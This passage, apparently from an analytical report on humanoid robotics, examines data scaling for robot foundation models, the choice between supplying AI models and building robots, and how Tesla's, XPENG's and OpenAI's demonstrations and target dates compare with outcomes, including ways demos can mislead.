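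Motus2's developers ran the comparison themselves and may have chosen tasks that suited it. Even so, π0.5's result of zero out of 100 is striking, because the model had learned a good deal about household objects, although it had used only grippers. Recordings of human hands made the biggest difference, which supports Tesla's decision to copy the hand closely. A strong general model helps a robot work out what to do, but so far it has helped much less with physical contact. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also had this problem, as it could move blocks but nearly always failed at precise insertion.

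### Whether more data keeps helping

Figure trained Helix on 500 hours of teleoperation, close to the 400 hours of mobile-robot data used to train π0.5. Like Physical Intelligence, Figure needed so little data partly because its network had already been trained on images and text. But a buyer cannot tell from the number of hours how often Helix succeeds, or with which objects.

Generalist has bet on far more data. In November 2025 it had 270,000 hours, and it trained models on portions of different sizes to measure how the error in predicting the next movement fell. The result followed a power law:

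*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^*α*

Here *L* is the error, *D* is the amount of data, and *D*c and *α* are constants that Generalist fitted for each set of tasks. Halving the error takes 2^(1/*α*) times as much data. For illustration, that is about ten times as much if *α* is 0.3 and about a thousand times as much if it is 0.1. A lower error is also not quite the same as a higher success rate, because a small error matters much more at the rim of a port than in mid-air.

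Five months later, Generalist released GEN-1, with these success rates:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist's much-quoted averages of 19, 64 and 99 percent cover only these three tasks. The rise from 19 to 64 percent is the clearer evidence that more data helps, because the two models differed only in whether they had first trained on the large dataset. More data explains only part of the further rise to 99 percent, because GEN-1 also had better algorithms and reinforcement learning. Each GEN-1 result took only about one hour of robot data. Generalist says other tasks it tried did not reach 99 percent.

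GEN-1 also folded more than 200 boxes in a row. A robot with a success rate of exactly 99 percent would do that only 13 percent of the time. In another test, GEN-1 packed blocks over 1,800 times in a row, so its true success rate at that task must be well above 99 percent.

GEN-1 casts doubt on whether OpenAI's lead will carry over to robots. Generalist trained about 99 percent of GEN-1's parameters from scratch instead of starting from a language model. It calls vision-language training a "crutch" that helps while robot data is scarce. If that is right, OpenAI's advantage will shrink as the data grows. But folding the same kind of box 200 times needs little general knowledge, and in the π0.5 experiments web data mattered for unfamiliar objects and planning. A robot that has to find a failed drive among hundreds and decide how to handle it may still need vision-language training.

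Generalist spent months making its training runs stable and rebuilding its computing systems to handle petabytes of recordings. OpenAI has been solving similar problems for years, and that experience would also be useful, even if it trained a robot model from scratch.

The field may also be moving away from language models as a starting point. An NVIDIA developer post describes a rapid shift towards "world-action models", which start from a video model and predict both what will happen next and how the robot should move. OpenAI has experience with video models from developing Sora.

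By August 2026, Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, could attempt a task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59 percent over ten tasks, rising to 83 percent after brief training on five minutes of recordings. The tasks were short and simple, such as opening a jar or a zip. GEN-1.5 was pretrained without simulated data, yet a demonstration recorded in a simulator was sometimes enough to show the real robot what to do.

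#### Results from other groups

Other developers are increasing their data quickly. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, five months after Xiaomi described the 738 hours it had collected for tasks with Lego and towels.

More data usually helps, but the size of the gain varies widely. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), success at unfamiliar tasks rose from 17.1 percent with 300 hours of data to 27.3 percent with 5,000 and 44.1 percent with 30,000. The experiment did not hold computing power constant, so the extra data may not explain the whole increase. The model failed all 240 trials of opening or closing zips, regardless of how much data it had.

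*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the amount of training constant and varied only the hours of first-person recordings of people, from none to 7,831. Performance on four real tasks improved with each increase. With 80 trials per model, a difference of a few percentage points between two models could be chance, but a steady rise across all five probably isn't.

By contrast, *Scaling Dexterous Manipulation via Action Representation Pretraining* (2026) found that the success rate rose from 40.9 to 57.8 percent as human recordings increased from 10 to 500 hours, with no further improvement at 3,000, probably because the extra hours contained few new kinds of movement. *UniWAM* (2026) found that human recordings began to help only once the training data reached about 1,000 hours. So a small lab could test human video with too little data and wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

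*IronMind* (2026) deals more directly with a humanoid's hands. It used a robot called IRON-R01, possibly a version of XPENG's IRON. Increasing the pretraining data fortyfold, from 250 to 10,000 hours, reduced the error in how far the model opened the fingers by only about a fifth, from 20 to 16 millimetres. The remaining error is still more than the width of an ordinary network plug. The model made these predictions without seeing the results of its movements, so the error should be smaller when it can correct itself.

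Precise work may need a different remedy. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) tested peg insertion, stacking and rolling a ball, and found that the data needed to reach a given success rate followed this pattern:

log *N* = *A* + *B* / (*P* − *c*)

*N* is the amount of data, *P* is the error the task allows, and *A*, *B* and *c* are constants. As *P* approaches *c*, the amount of data grows without limit. Suppose *c* is 0.5 millimetres and *B* is 2. Tightening the tolerance from 2.5 to 1.5 millimetres would multiply the data needed by 2.7, tightening it from 1.5 to 1 millimetre would multiply it again by 7.4, and tightening it from 1 to 0.75 would multiply it by a further 55. If plugging in cables follows this rule, OpenAI would do better to lower *c* by reducing slack in the joints and improving force sensing than to keep recording more attempts.

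### What 10,000 robots would record in a day

Tesla's planned Academy would produce data at a rate none of these developers can match. If 10,000 robots practised without a break, they would log 240,000 robot-hours in a day:

| Dataset | Hours | Time for 10,000 robots to log as many |
|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues, mobile robots only | 400 | 2.4 minutes |
| Mossalgue, on Figure's Helix | 500 | 3 minutes |
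| *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, two tasks | 738 | 4.4 minutes |
| *GE-Act 2.0*, largest run | 30,000 | 3 hours |
| Guo and colleagues | over 100,000 | 10 hours |
| Generalist, GEN-0 | 270,000 | 27 hours |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | over 500,000 | 50 hours |

Robots also have to charge, wait for repairs and wait for someone to put back the objects they handle. If each robot collected eight useful hours of data a day, 10,000 robots would log 80,000 hours a day and match GEN-1's dataset in just over six days.

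A one-minute demonstration at 50 movements a second contains 3,000 examples of what to do. A one-minute attempt by a robot may provide only one piece of new information, whether the attempt worked, and the training program then has to estimate which of the 3,000 movements contributed to the result.

Practice also works only if some attempts succeed. If an attempt and a reset take two minutes together, 80,000 hours of practice a day allow 2.4 million attempts. A policy that works 1 percent of the time would succeed 24,000 times, which is plenty to learn from. A large fleet is most useful when successes are rare but possible. Even the zip that *GE-Act 2.0* failed to open 240 times might open in about one attempt in a hundred, and at that rate ten robots would succeed only about two dozen times a day. At a success rate of zero, however, 10,000 robots learn hardly more than ten do, so 易 is right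 to list demonstrations and human video among Tesla's sources as well.

Somebody also has to grade the attempts. Ai and colleagues found that adding lower-quality recordings could make a laundry-folding model worse, but the model kept improving when each recording was labeled for speed, quality and mistakes. π0.7 did worse on every task in that comparison when it was trained without the recordings that earlier models had made on their own, including failures. So practice data is valuable, but people supplied many of the labels. If a person needed one minute per attempt, grading 2.4 million a day would take 5,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Tesla will need a model that can judge success from the cameras, and OpenAI's skill with images and language should be useful for the same task.

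The largest difference may be variety. Black and colleagues trained models on recordings from 3 to 104 places, keeping the number of distinct examples the same, and the models trained on more places did better in new homes. The model trained on 104 places did about as well as one trained in the test rooms. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their data, performance on new tasks fell far more than when they removed a random fifth. Ten thousand robots in one building could repeat the same few hundred situations millions of times unless Tesla keeps changing the objects, furniture and lighting.

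Practice has one clear advantage, which is that the robot learns about its own fingers, gears and sensors. In *Scaling Dexterous Manipulation via Action Representation Pretraining*, 8.8 hours of robot recordings helped slightly more than 10 hours of human recordings, but less than 100 hours of human recordings. The robot data came from demonstrations rather than practice, but the result suggests that even a small amount of data from the robot's own body is useful, and that enough human data can help more.

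### The case for supplying AI to other companies' robots

OpenAI gave up on supplying only the AI models for robots after its deal with Figure ended, but several strong competitors still follow that strategy. Boston Dynamics' *Trends in Robotics* (2026) announced in January that Google DeepMind's models would go into Atlas. By July, DeepMind was also working with Apptronik, Agile Robots and more than 100 testers, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Skild AI has partnered with the robot makers ABB, Universal Robots and MiR, and Physical Intelligence has released the code and weights of its π0 model for anyone to adapt. Sacra's *Race to Supply Robot Brains* predicts that Skild's deals will put its model into existing industrial fleets and help it collect data faster. NVIDIA is building robot models too, and because it also sells chips, it can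 make money whichever companies' robots succeed.

Good technical evidence supports this strategy. Models improve when they are trained on data from several kinds of robot, and a supplier with many partners works with more robot bodies, buildings and tasks than a company with one humanoid. Partners also find uses that a lab might miss. Google DeepMind (2026) taught its Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 model to read gauges after Boston Dynamics raised the need, and made the model available to any developer in April.

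GEN-1 further strengthens the case that a lab needn't own its robots. If most of the data can come from people wearing cheap devices, and a new robot needs only about an hour of its own recordings per task, a lab hardly needs a fleet. It can also wait to see which humanoid is best, while a company that has spent billions on its own will find it much harder to switch.

Selling models to robot makers has commercial weaknesses. Free models such as π0 limit what a supplier can charge. A robot maker may leave once it can train its own model, as Figure did. The supplier also depends on other companies' hardware, much of which is Chinese and subject to the American restrictions on foreign robots.

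### The case for owning the robot

Mossalgue argues that a company with its own robot can collect the data it wants, revise the model and test it on the same hardware. The best experimental support for this comes from work on robot hands. In *Motus2*, further training on robot data raised average success from 51 to 84 percent. Gemini's alignment method was least effective on the humanoid. The experiments that went best with little or no data from the target robot mostly used two-jaw grippers, which are similar across robots, whereas fingered hands differ in their joints, size and sensors.

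But these results only show that a lab needs access to the right robot, which it could buy. Physical Intelligence tests its models on industrial arms that anyone can order, and OpenAI's own lab uses commercial arms. To justify designing a humanoid from scratch, OpenAI would have to gain something it cannot buy, such as touch sensors where its model needs them or joints with less slack. The precision results suggest that such changes could help as much as a great deal of extra data, though nobody has published a test comparing the same model on a purchased hand and on one designed for it.

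Ownership matters more once robots are at work. A company that operates its own fleet can record every failure and send out a corrected policy the next day. A supplier gets those recordings only if its customers agree to share them, and a carmaker may not want another company to have video of its production line. OpenAI could collect this data in its own data centres with robots it buys. It needs its own humanoid mainly if it wants the same access in other people's factories and homes. Otherwise, a robot maker could keep the data there and eventually replace OpenAI's model, as Figure did.

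## How much demonstrations, production figures and target dates prove

Altman expects a demonstration of OpenAI's robot in 2027, and it will probably be the first public evidence about the robot. Tesla and XPENG have given demonstrations and target dates for years, so their records are a reasonable guide to how much OpenAI's will prove.

### From an announcement to paid work

A company normally announces a humanoid, demonstrates it, builds it in quantity, uses it in its own buildings, and then gets outside customers to pay for the robot's work. News coverage often credits a company with a later stage than it has reached, as when it described Altman's promised demo as a "debut".

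Deposits can give the same false impression. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news, reports that the New York start-up Tuesday Labs is taking refundable $200 deposits for Voxel, a $20,000 home robot. The robot still needs a major hardware redesign and deliveries are due in 2028 or later, so the company is far from the last stage.

For Tesla, the best evidence is still the September report, The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. The table gives the furthest stage for which each company has good evidence:

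| Company | Furthest stage | Evidence | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announcement | Altman's "We will definitely do a humanoid" | 1 September 2026 | Sources podcast |
| Tesla | Use inside the company | Robots running set tasks in its factories | September 2026 | The Information |
| XPENG | Robots built | An IRON walked off the new production line | 8 September 2026 | Xinhua |
| Unitree | Outside customers buying robots | 5,215 humanoids sold | 2025 | Unitree's prospectus |
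| Agility | An outside customer paying for work | GXO's agreement to use Digit as a service | June 2024 | MoveTheNeedle.news |

Unitree sells far more robots than Agility, but mostly for research and entertainment. GXO, a logistics company, pays for the work that Agility's Digit robot does. Which company is ahead depends on whether sales or useful work matters more.

The eight IRONs on XPENG's car-show stand in November are a borderline case. They were closer to a demonstration than to ordinary use because the stand was the company's own, although they were doing a kind of job.

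The stages can also come out of order. Ubergizmo's *Leaked Tesla Optimus Humanoid Robot Gen 3 Cleaner Look* (2026) described pictures of the third-generation Optimus that surfaced in September, before Tesla had unveiled it. By then Tesla was reportedly building several hundred robots a week.

### What production figures leave out

Tesla (2026) listed 464,391 vehicles and 13.7 gigawatt-hours of energy storage in its third-quarter production release, but no robots. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, points out that Musk also gave no robot count when he repeated his timetable in December. A count of Optimus robots in the quarterly release would be much better evidence than a planned production rate of a million a year.

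The leaked output of 300 to 500 robots a week, if accurate, would be between 1.5 and 2.5 percent of the goal of 20,000 a week reported alongside it in *Tesla Wants to Build 20,000 Optimus Robots a Week* (Gil, 2026). A count of robots built also doesn't show how many passed inspection, how many still work, or what they are used for.

Construction progress is harder to exaggerate, because anyone can photograph a building. 中新经纬's *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展* (2026) reports that Tesla's second Optimus factory, in Texas, will cover more than 7 million square feet and that about 65 percent of its main structure was complete by 18 November. Tesla is clearly spending a lot of money on it. But Tesla plans to finish the structure by the end of 2026 and start initial production at about the same time, which seems possible only if production begins in a finished part of the building.

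The largest forecast has no date, so no result could ever contradict it. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk predicted that Optimus could eventually bring in around 80 percent of Tesla's revenue and the Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi, about 15 percent, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). That leaves 5 percent for everything else. 易 puts third-quarter revenue at $28 billion, or about $112 billion a year. If the present business stayed the same size and became that 5 percent, Optimus would bring in about $1.8 trillion a year. At $20,000 each, that would mean 90 million robots a year, eight times the combined output Tesla hopes for from California and Texas. The car business might shrink, which would make the forecast less extreme.

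### Forecasts and outcomes

Most of the other forecasts are easier to check:

| Company and date | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2021 | A humanoid called the Tesla Bot | A prototype walked on stage in September 2022 |
| Tesla, September 2022 | People can probably buy one within three to five years | Not on sale; the five years end in September 2027 |
| Tesla, July 2024 | Low production for its own use in 2025 and, Musk hoped, high production for other companies in 2026 | No outside deliveries, and none expected before late 2027 |
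| Tesla, January 2025 | Several thousand robots built in 2025, against a plan for 10,000 | At most 500, by Omdia's estimate |
| Tesla, January 2026 | Sales to the public by the end of 2027 | Open |
| Tesla, March 2026 | Production from summer 2026 and high volume around summer 2027 | Start announced on 21 October; scale now due around the fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Tesla, October 2026 | Deliveries to outside companies around the end of 2027 | Open; repeated on 3 December |
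| XPENG, late 2025 | Production in late 2026, with robots in shops, offices and factories by the end of that year | Production moved to January 2027, shops to early 2027 and factories to an unspecified date |
| XPENG, May 2026 | Mass production by the end of 2026 and first use in its shops in early 2027 | Production moved to January 2027; shop date unchanged |
| XPENG, November 2026 | Outside business customers from the second quarter of 2027 | Open |
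| OpenAI, September 2026 | A demonstration in 2027 | Open |

Musk's 2022 forecast is close to failing. *Elon Musk debuts humanoid Tesla robot to cheering crowd* (Krisher and O'Brien, 2022) quotes him as saying "within three to five years" at an event on 30 September 2022. If Tesla first delivers to outside companies at the end of 2027, it will miss the five-year limit by about three months, and ordinary buyers will probably wait longer. Musk also guessed that the robot would sell for under $20,000, which nobody can check until Tesla sets a price.

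Tesla missed its 2025 targets more clearly. On the January 2025 earnings call, Musk said the internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 robots that year. He said Tesla would probably fall short but still expected it to build several thousand. If "several thousand" means at least 3,000, Tesla built at most a sixth of that number, by Omdia's estimate.

At Davos in January 2026, Musk promised sales to the public by the end of 2027, but only once Tesla was confident of very high reliability and safety and a wide range of functions. Engadget's *Elon Musk just told Davos that Tesla will sell humanoid robots* (2026) says this condition gives him an out. The condition is sensible for a 70-kilogram machine that can fall on people, but it also lets him describe any delay as caution.

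It is unclear whether the Davos promise still stands. In October, Musk spoke of deliveries to companies, starting with industrial jobs. According to Modern Robotics, he told shareholders in December that Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year. *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026) mentions only customers outside Tesla, around the end of 2027, and Hale also found that reports of the meeting worded the home timetable differently. A sale to one factory in December 2027 would keep the October promise but not the one made at Davos in January.

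Tesla's recent target dates have been more accurate. Teslarati's *Tesla showcases Optimus humanoid robot at AWE 2026 in Shanghai* (2026) reports Musk's March forecast that production would start very slowly in the summer and reach high volume around the following summer. Tesla announced the start of production about a month after summer ended, though it had been building test units for months. Its target date for high volume is now roughly one quarter later than Musk forecast.

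In July 2024 Musk hoped to supply other companies in 2026. By October 2026 the target was around the end of 2027. If the original target meant the end of 2026, it slipped by 12 months over 27 months. As a crude projection, the same rate of delay would put the first outside deliveries around the end of 2028. That seems a better guess than late 2027, although two forecasts are very little evidence and the earlier one was for high production, not first deliveries.

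XPENG's record is shorter and better. Carscoops reported that it planned to start production in late 2026, and eWeek's *China’s XPENG Plans Humanoid Robot Mass Production by 2026* (2026) repeated the plan in May. The target has since slipped by only weeks, to January 2027. But it is also easier to meet, because XPENG now means only "hardware mass production". The company has also scaled back the robot's planned work, from the factory jobs in the Carscoops report to reception work.

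OpenAI has given only one target date for its own robot and has until 31 December 2027 to meet it, so it has no record to judge yet. Almost any demonstration would meet the target.

### How a demonstration can mislead

In October, according to Lambert, Musk himself argued that many of other companies' humanoids look impressive but only run scripted routines that would not hold up in the real world. If every object is in a known place, a robot can replay a recorded movement without recognising anything. Moving a cup ten centimetres to the left would reveal this, but audiences rarely get to try such a test.

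A hidden operator is harder to detect, because a person can adjust when a cup is moved. In January 2024, Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed an operator's hand at the edge of the frame, and Musk then acknowledged that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. Engadget reproduces a December 2025 post with a clip that, according to the poster, shows an operator taking off a headset and an Optimus falling over.

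Showing only the best take can make an unreliable robot look reliable. If a robot succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A robot that succeeds one time in five therefore has about a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 takes. A video of that success would be real, but it would leave out the failed takes.

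Speeding up a video hides how slowly many robots work. At ten times normal speed, NEO's five minutes at the dishwasher would have shrunk to 30 seconds, close to what a person needs. Many developers show the playback speed in a corner of the video, and people walking past in the background can also reveal that it has been sped up.

Established sellers also make uninformative videos. *Media Monitor* describes one in which Unitree's new H2-X fights off an intruder, lifts a car off a trapped person and pulls a pedestrian out of traffic. The video does not make clear whether an operator was controlling the robot. Unitree claims the robot lasts about eight hours, but the caption describes this as standing time, which matters to few customers.

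### Tesla's October 2024 event

At Tesla's "We, Robot" event in California on 10 October 2024, Optimus robots danced, served drinks and chatted with guests. Several news organisations then found that people had controlled much of this remotely. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese site that records corporate controversies, reports that investors and analysts called the presentation dishonest and misleading.

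Bloomberg reported that the robots at the event walked using AI while Tesla employees remotely controlled many of their interactions with guests. If so, the event showed that the balance software worked in a crowd, that the hands could hold a cup when a person directed them, and that Tesla's radio link was fast enough for conversation. These capabilities are useful for a company that wants to collect training data by teleoperation.

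The evidence about the robot's intelligence was much weaker. When a guest asked for a drink and got a witty answer, an operator may have understood the request, found the right cup and decided how to hand it over, though the guest would naturally conclude that the robot had done so. The dancing didn't need an operator, but it required little intelligence because a dance is the same every time.

An Nvidia executive defended Tesla soon afterwards, arguing that remote control of a humanoid is itself an advanced technology and a step towards autonomy. He was right about the engineering, but the evening would have drawn much less criticism if Tesla had put up a sign explaining who was controlling what. At least one robot did tell a guest, when asked, that a human was assisting it, but Tesla should have told guests this without their having to ask.

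### The promised Optimus video

On 21 October, Musk responded to this kind of doubt by promising a video without pre-programming within a month or two. In an interview that 中新经纬 reported on 19 November, he promised an "authentic" demonstration within two months. He said it would show the robot in everyday interaction rather than edited highlights, without a fixed routine, a hidden operator or an ideal setting.

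The video does not seem to have appeared by early December, but it isn't late yet. The October promise set a deadline of about 21 December, and the November one extended it to around the middle of January.

At the start of December, Musk also presented "Groktimus". *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) describes it as a combination of Tesla's driving and robot-vision technology with SpaceX's Grok model. In the live demonstration, the software played games on a computer. Fast reactions to a changing picture would be useful in a robot, but playing a computer game doesn't involve physical friction or the risk of breaking objects.

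A few days later, Tesla's British branch posted a short video of a robot hand. The hand fits parts into a small watch, lays the last card on a card house, picks up a raspberry without crushing it, rolls a coin across its fingers and plays a piano. 박 (2026), in *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시*, dates the post to 5 December, presumes it is a concept video and notes that the hand's specifications are unknown.

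If the Tesla hand video is a concept video, it shows what Tesla would like the hand to do. Even real footage would not show how many attempts each task took, who controlled the hand or how long the hand lasted. Assembling a watch would be a remarkable result just six weeks after Tesla's chief executive called the hand the main unsolved issue, so the video needs more supporting evidence than one showing a simpler task would.

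The post advertised a showing of Optimus at Battersea Power Station in London. Modern Robotics' *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (2026) dates the post to 4 December, probably because of the time difference with Korea. At the event, on 5 and 6 December, visitors saw a real robot wave to them and handle objects on a table, but they did not see it assemble a watch. Two reports that Modern Robotics cites identify the robot as version 2.5, which is older than the one now on Tesla's production line.

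### What the companies can say in reply

Demonstrations are aimed at possible recruits and suppliers as well as customers. Krisher and O'Brien note that many people in the audience in 2022 were possible recruits. The prototype that night walked slowly and waved, and three men had to carry a newer version onstage. That was poor evidence of a product, but it showed engineers that Tesla was serious and that plenty of interesting work remained. A supplier that makes small gears has to buy tools long before large orders arrive, and it will do so more readily after watching the robot walk.

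Missed dates also don't show that a goal is impossible. In 2019 Musk promised a fleet of robotaxis by the end of 2020. Tesla missed that date but now runs driverless taxis. According to 刘, the service covers eight cities in Texas and Florida, and by Tesla's own count its robotaxis have driven over 10 million autonomous miles. Some delays are also outside a company's control. In January Musk expected regulators in Europe and China to approve Tesla's driving software in February, and in December he was still hoping for both approvals that month.

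These are good replies to someone who thinks humanoids will never work, but they don't much help a factory manager decide whether to count on having one in 2028. For that decision, a company's record of missed dates is what matters. Companies can also benefit from an optimistic date whether or not they meet it. Engadget reports that Tesla's shares rose by more than 3 percent after the Davos promise, though shares move for many reasons. At Tesla's early December value of about $1.68 trillion, a 3 percent rise is worth about $50 billion.

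Tom Ryden, who runs the robotics start-up incubator MassRobotics, told Krisher and O'Brien that impressive demonstrations in the past had not led to real uses that justified the excitement. More than two decades ago, Honda's Asimo could already pour a drink into a cup in a carefully arranged show.

### What OpenAI would need to disclose

OpenAI could make its 2027 demonstration much more informative than most without revealing how its model works. If the robot's first job is in data centres, plugging in cables is the obvious test.

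Someone outside OpenAI should choose the task and the place, preferably on the day of the demonstration. A journalist might bring a type of cable OpenAI did not select and ask the robot to connect it in another company's building. OpenAI should also describe the most similar task in its training data. Otherwise, outsiders cannot know whether "unfamiliar" means a new kind of connector or only a new colour of cable.

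It should then report every attempt, including the failures, and define success beforehand. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a robot that succeeds in its only attempt could have a true success rate as low as 5 percent. Twenty successes in 20 attempts would raise that lower limit to 86 percent. With 90 successes in 100 attempts, the true rate would probably be between 83 and 94 percent, which is precise enough to compare with another robot.

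A success rate can leave out human help, so OpenAI should count each time an operator took control, gave the robot a hint or put a dropped plug back within reach. Figure's BMW results omitted this count, so they don't show how much labour the robots saved. The number of people on duty also matters because a robot that needs a full-time supervisor saves very little labour, even if the supervisor seldom steps in.

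The video should run at normal speed, without cuts and with a clock in view. A technician's time for the same job would give viewers a comparison. A robot that takes four times as long could still be useful at night in a building OpenAI owns, but probably not at a customer's site where each minute of an outage is expensive.

OpenAI should also report how many hours the robot had run, how often it had stopped and which parts had needed replacing. A successful ten-minute demonstration reveals almost nothing about wear. A few hundred hours of operation would begin to expose weaknesses like the forearm fault that Figure found at BMW, though OpenAI would have to start the test well before the demonstration.

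Finally, OpenAI should say who built the robot's body. If it runs its model on another company's humanoid, a strong result would support Altman's view that the brain matters most, but it would not be evidence that OpenAI can build actuators. If OpenAI built the body itself, a failure could come from the model or the hardware, and the company would need to publish enough detail for others to tell which.
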